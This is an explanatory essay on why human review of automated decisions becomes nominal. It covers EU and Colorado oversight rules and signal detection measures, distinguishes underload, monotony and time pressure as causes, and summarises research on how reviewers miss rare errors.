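# Underload, monotony and time pressure as three causes of nominal human review

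## What human review is required to do, and when it is nominal

A hiring manager has one vacancy and several hundred applications. Software scores and ranks the candidates, and the manager decides whether to hire the one at the top. Lenders, hospitals, welfare offices and police forces use similar arrangements, in which an automated system makes a recommendation and a person reviews it before it takes effect. This is commonly called having a "human in the loop". A human-in-the-loop mandate is a legal or organisational rule that a person must review an automated decision or be able to override it. Lawmakers and companies adopt such mandates because AI systems make mistakes, some of them discriminatory, and a person who examines each case could in principle catch them.

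The manager can read work samples, interview several people from different parts of the list, and then choose, or she can see the first name and click "approve". The file looks much the same either way, but the second is a nominal review, in which a person signs off on a decision without an examination that could have changed it.

A review is nominal when the reviewer does not really examine the case or cannot change the result. Even a conscientious reviewer with eight seconds per case signs without a real examination. A reviewer who studies a case closely also reviews it only nominally if her employer forbids her to reject it. But a manager who reads everything and then agrees with the software by hiring its top-ranked candidate has reviewed the decision, because what she read might have led her to choose someone else.

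Regulators still have to decide whether to judge a review by its quality, meaning how independent and thorough the reviewer was, or by whether the reviewer changed the outcome. Participants raised the question at an October 26, 2026 hearing on Colorado's new rules for automated decision-making technology (ADMT), according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). The definition of nominal review depends on quality. A test based on changed outcomes would fail a careful reviewer of an accurate system, who seldom finds anything to change.

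### What the mandates require

The best-known mandate is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers high-risk systems, including software for hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

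Neither article sets a time per case or a caseload, though a broad reading of "support" might cover both. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, who found few specifications in the Act on technical design. Most of the responsibility for working out suitable oversight measures therefore falls on the provider. These duties do not apply yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

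The older European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Human involvement can take a decision outside this restriction, so an organisation has a motive to add a person for show. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, anticipated this in its guidelines, writing that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, endorsed the guidelines in 2018. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score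 can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its paper *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives advice on human oversight of automated decisions, expressly without interpreting the law. The EDPS contrasts meaningful oversight, which improves the quality of decisions, with a "merely procedural formality, or symbolic gesture". The paper also discusses the reviewer's working day in more detail than the AI Act and the GDPR guidelines do. It advises organisations to give reviewers sufficient time, which varies with the decision. For example, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a traffic offence. Organisations usually automate to decide faster, so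 they are likely to cut this time.

The EDPS asks for working conditions that include stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours. Its example is content moderation, which large technology companies often subcontract. After software flags a post, a moderator has to judge it within seconds, and many moderators look at violence and child abuse material without mental health support.

Colorado has gone furthest in making the reviewer's time a legal matter. The state legislature passed its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act in May 2026 to replace its 2024 AI law, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The Act applies when a tool's output materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about a job, loan or housing. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner found no general exception for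 companies whose staff review every output (*Colorado's Updated AI Law*, 2026).

The detail is in the implementing rules, which the state's Department of Law adopted on November 19, 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a commentary for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If a tool produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

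- she made an independent review of "substantial information, other than the ADMT output";
- she "had the time reasonably necessary" for that review;
- she had the authority and the subject expertise to carry it out;
- the employer has made a decision that went against the output.

In an example from the rules, similar to the one at the start of this section, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies to her, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. A manager who hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. Many real cases will fall between these two. Some managers interview mainly the candidates with the highest scores, and the ranking may then still have materially influenced the hire, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates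 Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026).

In Colorado, a shortage of time for review deprives the employer of one way to show that the tool had no material influence, and the ordinary duties of notice and disclosure then apply. The shortage is not itself an offence. Staney notes that the presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool, not whether anyone discriminated.

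A second kind of review comes after the decision. A person who receives an adverse outcome can ask for a "meaningful human review", and the statute requires the reviewer to have authority to approve, modify or override the decision (Duane Morris, *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions*, 2026). The company has 45 days to finish, and AI "may not assist" the reviewer, according to the rules as quoted by Staney. The right extends only as far as review is commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists relevant factors, including the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review and the supply of qualified staff, and reports that a company that refuses must support its refusal with specific evidence.

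In early December 2026, the Colorado rules had been adopted but were not yet final. They become final twenty days after publication, and the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Enforcement may start later because the AI company xAI is challenging the Act in federal court. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and a court order bars enforcement until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's motion (Moore & Van Allen, *Colorado ADMT Act Update*, 2026). Through 2030, the attorney general must also generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation.

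All of these texts mention authority, and most mention competence or expertise. The AI Act and the GDPR guidelines leave out time, while the EDPS recommends it and Colorado counts it as evidence. But the EDPS does not include time in its core list of four necessary conditions for effective oversight, which it adopts from the philosopher and computer scientist Sarah Sterz and her colleagues: a means to intervene, access to relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer could meet all four conditions and still approve 600 cases in a working day without examining any of them.

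### Catches, misses and false alarms

Whether a reviewer is useful depends separately on what happens to the wrong recommendations and to the right ones. Engineers and psychologists developed a vocabulary for this in the 1950s, called signal detection theory, to describe people who watched radar screens or listened for faint tones. Every reviewed case ends in one of four ways.

| | Reviewer rejects the recommendation | Reviewer approves the recommendation |
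|---|---|---|
| **AI is wrong** | Catch | Miss |
| **AI is right** | False alarm | Correct approval |

Suppose a welfare office sends a reviewer 1,000 AI recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The prevalence, meaning the share of reviewed cases in which the AI is wrong, is then 5%. A careful reviewer catches 30 of the 50 wrong cases but also raises 95 false alarms among the 950 right ones, so 885 of her verdicts are correct. A nominal reviewer who approves everything unread gives 950 correct verdicts. He has the higher overall accuracy, even though he catches none of the 50 wrong decisions.

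Two properties of a reviewer lie behind such counts. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong cases from right ones. The response criterion is how much evidence she demands before she calls a case wrong. The theory's simplest version, which assumes that the evidence in both groups of cases follows normal curves of equal width, has a formula for each. Let H be the share of wrong cases that she catches, F the share of right cases that she rejects, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

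sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The careful reviewer has H = 0.60 and F = 0.10, so d′ is about 1.53 and c about 0.51. A more reluctant reviewer catches only 15 of the 50 wrong cases but raises only 19 false alarms. Her d′ is also about 1.53, but her c is about 1.29. She can tell good recommendations from bad ones just as well, but because she objects less readily, 15 more wrong decisions go through.

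Reviewers may see a problem with an output and still be reluctant to override it. The EDPS notes that they may fear the consequences if they do so and the system turns out to have been right. It also cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

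In nominal review, the verdict does not depend on whether the case is wrong, so the reviewer's sensitivity is zero in practice, whatever it would have been had she looked. This is hard to detect from the records because a reviewer with an extreme criterion leaves the same trace. A thousand approvals in a row could come from someone who never opened the files or from someone who had doubts but approved every case anyway.

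The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change, is only a little more informative. The reluctant reviewer rejects 34 of 1,000 cases, a rate of 3.4%. A reviewer who rejected 34 cases at random would have the same rate but would catch only one or two of the 50 errors. Colorado's rule that a decision against the output counts as evidence of real review has this weakness, although the other items on the list, such as independent information and adequate time, partly make up for it.

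Automation bias and complacency are different from nominal review, though writers on human oversight sometimes use the terms as if they were synonyms for it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Complacency is the habit of monitoring an automated system less closely than its actual errors warrant, because one expects it to work. In a 2023 study from the journal *Radiology* that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. They read the images themselves and could have disagreed with the system, so their review was biased but not nominal.

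Both terms also leave out the cause. A reviewer may follow the machine because she has no time to look further, because the last 300 checks all came out the same way, or because nothing has happened for hours and her attention has lapsed. "Automation bias" describes her behaviour in each case but not the working conditions that produced it.

### Several causes under one label

Critics of human oversight are usually right that review has become a formality, but they often stop at a single list of reasons, in which lack of time, fatigue, distraction and lack of authority all lead to the same symbolic review.

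The EDPS paper, though careful, groups very different workplaces together because it organises its cases by the mistaken assumption each one refutes, such as the assumption that reviewers know what to do or are able to do it. In its Polish case, the public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories from 2014 to 2019, with client advisers as the human check. The advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on overriding the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS concludes that the advisers could not intervene meaningfully, which seems correct. But a lighter workload would not have helped in an office where the manager had banned overrides, and the paper does not show how much each factor contributed to the failure.

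The problem is clearer in the EDPS's discussion of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car was driving itself, and the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone when the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The EDPS then gives general advice, recommending clear interfaces with prompt alerts, enough time to assess the system's decisions, and duties that prevent cognitive overload. Alerts might have helped the driver, but protection from overload fits the case poorly, because she had attention to spare for television.

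Staney argues from a practitioner's perspective that employers have spent two years taking time away from the point where Colorado now demands it. He notes that US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October 2026 while recruiting teams stayed lean, so each recruiter has less time for each list of candidates. He also cites a survey of close to 5,000 workers. Among those who use several AI systems, 59% said that delegating to and managing these systems had become a meaningful part of the job, but only 24% found it in their job description or performance goals.

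The conclusion is plausible, but neither figure measures minutes per candidate. National job openings are a distant proxy for one recruiter's queue. The survey concerns undefined work, which is a separate problem from lack of time, because a recruiter who doesn't know what her review should involve would click through the list even with a light caseload.

Other texts, and other parts of these texts, do separate the factors. The EDPS gives working conditions and time for review separate headings in its advice to organisations. Colorado's rules list time, authority and expertise as distinct items of evidence, so an employer cannot substitute one for another unnoticed. Langer and colleagues divide the human factors further. One of the seminar's working groups named workload, attention management and motivation as separate challenges, alongside automation bias and training, and called the whole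 subject "old human factors wine in a new bottle". Researchers on aviation and industrial control rooms did study most of these problems decades before the first AI mandates.

Even so, a heading such as "workload" covers opposite situations. The moderator with seconds per image has too much work and the driver in the self-driving car had too little, and both missed things. Separating such cases requires defining each condition by its cause.

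## Three conditions defined by their causes

Four facts about a review job are enough to define underload, monotony and time pressure: the number of cases in a shift, the time needed to check one case adequately, the time the reviewer has, and how much the cases differ. An organisation can establish all four before the work starts. Attention and tiredness would be a poorer basis for the definitions, because they vary from person to person and a tired reviewer looks much the same whatever the cause.

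Underload occurs when the work requires too little of the reviewer, with long stretches in which nothing needs a response. Monotony occurs when the reviewer is busy with near-identical checks. Time pressure occurs when the reviewer has less time per case than an adequate check needs.

An adequate check is one thorough enough for a competent, rested reviewer to find the kinds of error the review is meant to catch. To learn how long it takes, an organisation has to time such reviewers at work, not calculate it from the schedule. If a company with 1,200 cases a day and one reviewer decides that a check takes 24 seconds because that is all the shift allows, it will never discover that its reviewer has too little time.

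### Utilisation

Utilisation is the time the cases need divided by the time the reviewer has. If n is the number of cases in a shift, t the average time an adequate check needs, and T the reviewer's time in the shift, then

utilisation = (n × t) / T

Above 1, adequate review of every case is impossible, however able and willing the reviewer is.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on fields where anyone may submit work for review, gives the same limit in the form V × L ≤ C, where V is the volume of outputs, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Naito's "coverage ratio", C/(V × L), is the inverse of utilisation. When it falls below one, either some outputs go unreviewed or reviewers look at each one less thoroughly.

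Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. That caution matters more for the inputs than for the arithmetic, because L depends on how deep a review the institution requires and C shrinks when reviewers are tired or overloaded.

L also includes more than reading. Naito divides it into triage (deciding what kind of statement it is, and so which standard applies), judgment of the content, and response, such as drafting a reasoned rejection. An objection therefore usually takes longer than an approval. If a check takes two minutes and a rejection adds ten minutes of paperwork, each objection takes up the time of five other checks, which gives a reviewer who is already behind a reason to approve.

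### Three desks

Three hypothetical desks each have one reviewer working an 8-hour shift. The AI at each desk is wrong in one case out of 500, an error prevalence of 0.2%.

| | Desk A | Desk B | Desk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per shift | 12 | 480 | 1,200 |
| Time an adequate check needs | 15 minutes | 45 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Checking time needed per shift | 3 hours | 6 hours | 40 hours |
| Time available per case | 40 minutes | 60 seconds | 24 seconds |
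| Utilisation | 0.375 | 0.75 | 5.0 |
| Variety of cases | High | Very low | High |
| Wrong cases | One in about 42 shifts | About one a shift | 2.4 a shift |
| Condition | Underload | Monotony | Time pressure |

The reviewer at Desk A works nights at a bank, where software proposes freezing accounts that it links to fraud. Each proposal takes 15 minutes to investigate properly, but only twelve arrive each night, so she has nothing to review for five of her eight hours. About one proposal every two months is wrong.

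At Desk B, software reads the total on each receipt and enters it in an expense claim, and the reviewer compares the two numbers. She does this 480 times a shift. She has two hours to spare but is never idle for long.

The reviewer at Desk C handles insurance claims of many kinds. She would need 40 hours to check one shift's claims properly, so the company has given her the work of five people. She can give every claim 24 seconds, or she can check 240 claims properly and approve the other 960 unread. Even if she is fully attentive, she can properly check only a fifth of the claims. If she picks them at random and finds every error in them, she will catch about one wrong recommendation every two shifts, while nearly four others go through. Managers who count the errors she reports will therefore think the AI makes about a fifth as many errors as it does.

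The error rate is the same at all three desks, so it cannot distinguish them, but errors this rare make review harder at each.

Utilisation alone does not separate the conditions either. A reviewer who examines 24 planning applications a day, at an average of 15 minutes each, also has six hours of work in an eight-hour shift. Her utilisation is 0.75, the same as at Desk B, but her cases differ and each calls for some thought, so none of the three conditions applies to her.

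### Fatigue, monotony, reduced vigilance and satiation in ISO 10075

Ergonomics, the study of how work fits the people who do it, has a standard vocabulary for similar distinctions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out the terms in ISO 10075, *Ergonomic principles related to mental work-load* (1991). ISO replaced it with a revised edition, *Ergonomic principles related to mental workload* (2017), which it confirmed in 2023.

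ISO borrows the terms "stress" and "strain" from engineering. Mental stress is the total of the outside influences that affect a person mentally, and mental strain is their immediate effect within the person. Neither term is negative in itself. Strain can warm a worker up or help her learn, but it can also impair her, and ISO distinguishes four such impairments.

| State of the worker | Where it arises | Typical signs | How it lifts |
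|---|---|---|---|
| Mental fatigue | After strain, depending on its intensity, duration and timing | Tiredness, more errors, less result for the same effort | Rest |
| Monotony | Long, uniform, repetitive tasks | Drowsiness, uneven performance, slower responses | A change of task or surroundings |
| Reduced vigilance | Monitoring tasks with little variation | Poorer detection | A change of task or surroundings |
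| Mental satiation | Repetitive tasks or situations | Agitated rejection of the work, a sense of "marking time" | A change of task or surroundings |

ISO groups the last three as "fatigue-like states". It uses "monotony" to mean a drowsy state of the worker, whereas the monotony at Desk B is a feature of the job that can produce such a state.

According to a note in the 1991 edition, monotony and reduced vigilance differ in the circumstances that cause them, not in their effects. Someone diagnosing a failing review therefore cannot tell from a reviewer's dull, slow behaviour which of the two she has, and must look at the job instead.

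The 2017 edition keeps most of this. Recovery from fatigue still requires rest, and the fatigue-like states still "quickly disappear" after a change of task. ISO (2017) also repeats that monotony and reduced vigilance have different causes, but now specifies that their shared effects are on performance and on symptoms of alertness.

It adds that people do not necessarily recover from monotony as soon as they change tasks, which fits poorly with "quickly disappear" unless monotony is read as a partial exception. It also adds that monotony usually develops more slowly than reduced vigilance. The two states therefore differ in one observable respect, which slightly weakens the 1991 claim, but an employer who wants to use the difference would have to follow a reviewer closely from the start of her shift.

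The definition of satiation has not changed, judging by the 2017 wording that the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) reproduces in its glossary entry *Mental satiation*. Satiation differs from the other conditions in that the 1991 edition describes the satiated worker's activation as unchanged or even raised. Coffee would not help a satiated reviewer at Desk B, who might be wide awake, angry, and clicking "approve" to get the receipts out of her sight.

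Reduced vigilance roughly matches Desk A and monotony roughly matches Desk B, but a vigilance decrement, the fall in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on, could appear at either desk. The 2017 edition gives "monitoring or inspection tasks" as its example of where reduced vigilance occurs, and comparing receipts is a kind of inspection as well as a repetitive task. *Vigilance* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, likewise counts both radar watching and industrial inspection as vigilance tasks. Both last a long time and require detecting infrequent, unpredictable signals among other events, as does the work at both desks. The more reliable difference is that the reviewer at Desk A mostly waits, while the reviewer at Desk B mostly works.

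The first part of the standard defines no state that corresponds to time pressure. A later part on the design of work mentions "preventing overload as well as underload", according to the British edition, BSI's *Ergonomic principles related to mental workload*. But the 1991 definitions leave out feelings of overload and boredom, because people differ too much in these or because research was still inconclusive. The omission matters little here, since a shortage of time is not a state of the worker.

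### Why time pressure differs in kind

Suppose a rested and motivated reviewer starts at each desk at nine in the morning. At Desk A, if a proposal arrives at five past nine, she investigates it properly. At Desk B, she compares the first receipt with the first claim and would notice a wrong total. Underload and monotony impair review by changing the reviewer's state, which takes time. At Desk C, she is just as fresh, but time pressure affects her review from the first claim, because the claim needs two minutes and her schedule allows 24 seconds.

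Naito cites evidence from patent offices that time pressure weakens review. When promotion left examiners fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid. Promoted examiners presumably know the job, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

The reviewer at Desk C can review the first claim adequately by taking her full two minutes over it, but that leaves less time for later claims. However she arranges the day, the schedule leaves 32 hours of checking undone, and anyone could have calculated this the evening before.

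A better objection is that earlier cases affect how a reviewer handles later ones. A reviewer at Desk A who has found nothing wrong for two months will expect to find nothing wrong in tomorrow's first case, however well she slept. The fatigue-like states ISO describes lift when the work changes, but she keeps what she has learned about the AI's record. The contrast is therefore clearest on a reviewer's first day, when a newcomer at Desk A or B can review her first case well, but a newcomer at Desk C can't without neglecting other cases.

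Time pressure can also tire people, and Naito allows for this by letting capacity fall under overload. Desk C may well get worse towards evening, but its reviewers are already short of time at nine o'clock, and they still have 24 seconds per claim after a break.

### Hallsworth's two problems

In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* (2026), Hallsworth distinguishes "verification burdens", which come from too much cognitive stimulus, from "vigilance atrophy", which comes from too little. He argues that the same person can suffer from both on the same day, and that they call for almost opposite responses.

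His evidence for the burden is a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers who used AI. Those who had to do a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. Some described mental fog, headaches and difficulty concentrating, and several had to step away from the computer to recover. His examples of atrophy are forecasts about radiologists who sign off on most of the scans an AI has already read, and compliance officers who wave through transactions a model has already sorted.

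The contrast improves on a single heading such as "workload", but it still puts Desks A and B together. "Too little stimulus" describes both a compliance officer who is busy all day waving through hundreds of sorted transactions and a night-duty officer who has little to do while waiting for an alert. This matters because the two conditions need different treatment. Giving the compliance officer more transactions of the same kind would only lengthen her run of identical checks.

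The verification burden overlaps with time pressure but differs from it. Hallsworth mentions the volume of material as part of the problem, but the fog, the headaches and the relief from stepping away look like mental fatigue in ISO's sense, which is an effect on the worker. A reviewer with hard cases and a utilisation of 0.9 could become fatigued even though she has time for every case. A fresh reviewer at Desk C is not yet fatigued but is already unable to do the job.

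Hallsworth adds a factor that caseloads and minutes don't capture, the reviewer's trust in the model. Language models produce fluent explanations, complete with hedges and caveats, which can give the impression that they monitor their own errors. A reviewer who believes they do may relax. If she later finds out that they don't, she may spend a long time trying to work out how each answer came about. Her trust leads her to underestimate t, the time an adequate check needs, and her distrust increases the time she spends.

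He also speculates that experts who resent the machine may object to its output out of boredom or ill will. This would resemble satiation more than drowsiness, and it would produce false alarms. Such a reviewer overrides the machine often, so her record would make her look independent.

### Borderline desks

Some jobs fit the definitions less easily. If the twelve proposals at Desk A all arrive in the last hour of the shift, and the bank must decide on each before morning, the reviewer has one hour to do three hours of work. Her utilisation is still 0.375 over the whole shift, but it is 3 over that hour. She spends seven hours under underload and one under time pressure, much as Hallsworth suggests. Utilisation should therefore be calculated over the window in which the decision has to be made, which may be far shorter than a shift.

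If the receipts at Desk B double to 960, they need 12 hours and utilisation rises to 1.5, so monotony and time pressure are both present. These two can easily coincide, but underload cannot occur in the same hour as either, because a reviewer cannot be both waiting for work and busy with it. If the receipts fall to twelve a shift, she has nine minutes of work. The cases are still alike, but they no longer keep her busy, so her condition is underload.

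Utilisation above 1 guarantees time pressure somewhere in the shift, but utilisation below 1 does not rule it out if the employer fixes the time for each case. Suppose half the cases at a desk need one minute, the other half need three, and the software moves on to the next case after 2.1 minutes. The average checking time is two minutes and utilisation is about 0.95, but the reviewer has too little time for every harder case.

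Some reviewers have no separate cases to count. The safety driver in the Uber crash at Tempe, for example, was supposed to watch the road continuously. It makes more sense to calculate her utilisation from only the time that responses need, which puts it close to zero. Counting every minute of watching would put it at 1 and make a long drive on an empty road look like a full workload. Even with utilisation close to zero, she wasn't free to do other tasks, because she had to keep her eyes on the road.

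If the software at Desk B approves each claim automatically after a minute unless the reviewer objects, she presses a key about once a day and looks idle from across the room. But she still has to compare each receipt with its claim, so she has the same six hours of near-identical checks as before. Her condition is monotony if she does the checks, but if she has stopped doing them, an observer could easily mistake it for underload.

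It is also unclear how alike cases must be before the work counts as monotonous. A desk that rotates between four types of form has more variety than Desk B but less than most jobs. ISO gives no threshold and notes that individuals differ particularly markedly in the fatigue-like states. There is also no agreed utilisation below which a job becomes underloaded. The only sharp boundary is at a utilisation of 1, above which the work requires more time than is available.

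Desks can also move from one condition to another. Naito shows that if the load grows at a compound annual rate g and capacity stays fixed, the load exceeds capacity after

ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years,

where s is the initial capacity divided by the initial load. Desk B has s = 1/0.75, or about 1.33. At 30% growth a year, a rate that Naito uses for illustration, it passes a utilisation of 1 after about 13 months. Sudden jumps are possible too. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A similar jump would take a desk from 0.75 to about 2.0 in a month.

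The growth argument applies where outsiders can submit as much as they like. Naito explicitly excludes cases such as AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where the institution controls the caseload. An organisation that deploys many AI agents may face a similar problem internally. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list among their concerns oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

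### Nominal review by other routes

A review can be nominal even when none of the three conditions is present. The simplest reason is that the reviewer has no authority to disagree, as in the Polish employment offices where managers prohibited overrides. Naito cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs responsibility without having meaningful control.

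Authority can also be weaker in practice than on paper. A reviewer may have the right to override but fear the consequences of a mistake, as the EDPS noted, or face a long form for each objection. The form is a borderline case because it also makes objections take longer, which raises utilisation. Fear of blame is unrelated to time, so a smaller caseload would help a fearful reviewer find more errors, but she would still approve them.

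A reviewer may also have authority, time and attention and still fail to see the error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent, a system that writes and edits code on request. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an error that failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but had a "silent defect", meaning that it violated a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants moved on once the checks had passed and they were satisfied with the result.

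None of the three conditions fits this experiment well. The participants had something to do, the six tasks differed, and each person decided when to stop. Even so, they resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

Most of them did look. In 65 of the 71 cases the participant made at least one further check beyond the compulsory one. The researchers then traced what became of these checks:

- in 23 cases the participant checked only in a general way, for example by running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code;
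- in 40 cases the participant examined something specific to the task, and in 35 of those the check produced evidence that could reveal the defect;
- in 30 of those 35 the participant recognised the defect, and in 26 repaired it.

Participants resolved two more defects by other means.

In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the defect. Testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A participant who never thought of refunds could run many tests without finding the defect.

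Many of the general checks were nominal with respect to the defect under the definition of nominal review, since they could not have changed the participant's mind about it. Yet the people who made them were working and thought that they had reviewed the code. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The five participants who produced the evidence but misread it did not review nominally, because they examined the code in a way that could have changed the outcome.

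Skill is a more likely reason than lack of time for leaving defects unresolved. Participants who rated themselves as beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they didn't, but nobody had cut them short, and the longer figure presumably includes the time to repair the code.

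Knowing that the agent made mistakes may also have helped. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half of the session. After the researchers showed them their earlier results, they resolved 18 of 35 in the second half. They made extra checks equally often in both halves, but in the second half they more often recognised what the evidence showed. Practice could account for some of this improvement.

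The study has limits as a model of professional review. The researchers inserted the defects, the tasks were short, and some defects were far harder than others. Participants resolved 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another. One participant reported making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, so some misses probably came from low motivation. However, Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that working developers also struggle to review code written by agents, and that some treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

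Errors of this sort also limit what utilisation can measure, because the formula uses the time a competent reviewer needs. If a reviewer would not recognise the error however long she looked, no amount of time is adequate, and a utilisation of 0.4 wrongly makes her desk look well staffed. The problem is likely to be greater outside programming. Reid and colleagues point out that a program can verify much of an agent's software output, whereas legal work needs assessment by a qualified practitioner.

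## Rare errors, a difficulty under all three conditions

The AI's error rate depends on the AI and the cases it receives. The caseload, checking time, reviewer's hours and variety of the work depend on how the organisation sets up the job, and these conditions and the error rate can change independently. Suppose the software at Desk B is updated and now misreads one receipt in 500 instead of one in 20. The reviewer's utilisation and the monotony of her work stay the same, but she meets about one wrong total a shift instead of 24. At Desk C, the company could remove the time pressure by hiring four more reviewers. Each would then have two minutes per claim, and would meet a wrong one only about once every two shifts.

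Psychologists have studied rare targets mainly through visual search, in which people look for an object in a cluttered picture. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

### Tools, tumours and abnormal cells

The best-known experiment is in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Untrained people looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects, which roughly imitated a suitcase X-ray. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. A later review by the lead researcher, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016), gives the lower figure as 2% of pictures, with 2,000 trials at that level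 and a few hundred at 50%.

Researchers already knew that people miss rare signals during long watches, but those signals were brief, so a moment's inattention could make them miss one. In the tool experiment, observers could look at each picture for as long as they wanted.

Experts show the effect too. Cytologists in Boston and South Wales examined photographs of cells for signs of cervical cancer, and both groups missed more abnormal cells when these were rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained baggage screeners miss rare targets as well.

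The most realistic test is by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 breast-imaging specialists at a Boston hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The cases were added slowly enough that the share with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after the last case was added, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours.

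| Observers | Prevalence when rare | Missed when rare | Missed at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people, tools | 1% or 2% | 30% | 7% |
| Cytologists, Boston | 2% or 5% | 30% | 17% |
| Cytologists, South Wales | 2% or 5% | 42% | 27% |
| Radiologists, mammograms | About 1% | 30% | 12% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible.

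The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study, and workload and interruptions may have differed. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists would probably have tried harder in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real, and that this would have reduced misses there. They could not run the ideal experiment, because clinic staff would notice if the cancer rate rose to 50%, and it is impractical to ask radiologists to read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory.

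### Criterion or sensitivity

A higher miss rate for rare targets could reflect lower sensitivity or a stricter response criterion. The largest synthesis of this research, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), points clearly to the criterion. It pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence (1–30%) and a prevalence of 40–60%. At low prevalence, the criterion was 1.80 standard deviations more conservative (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, and the interval included zero. There was no detectable difference between professionals and novices.

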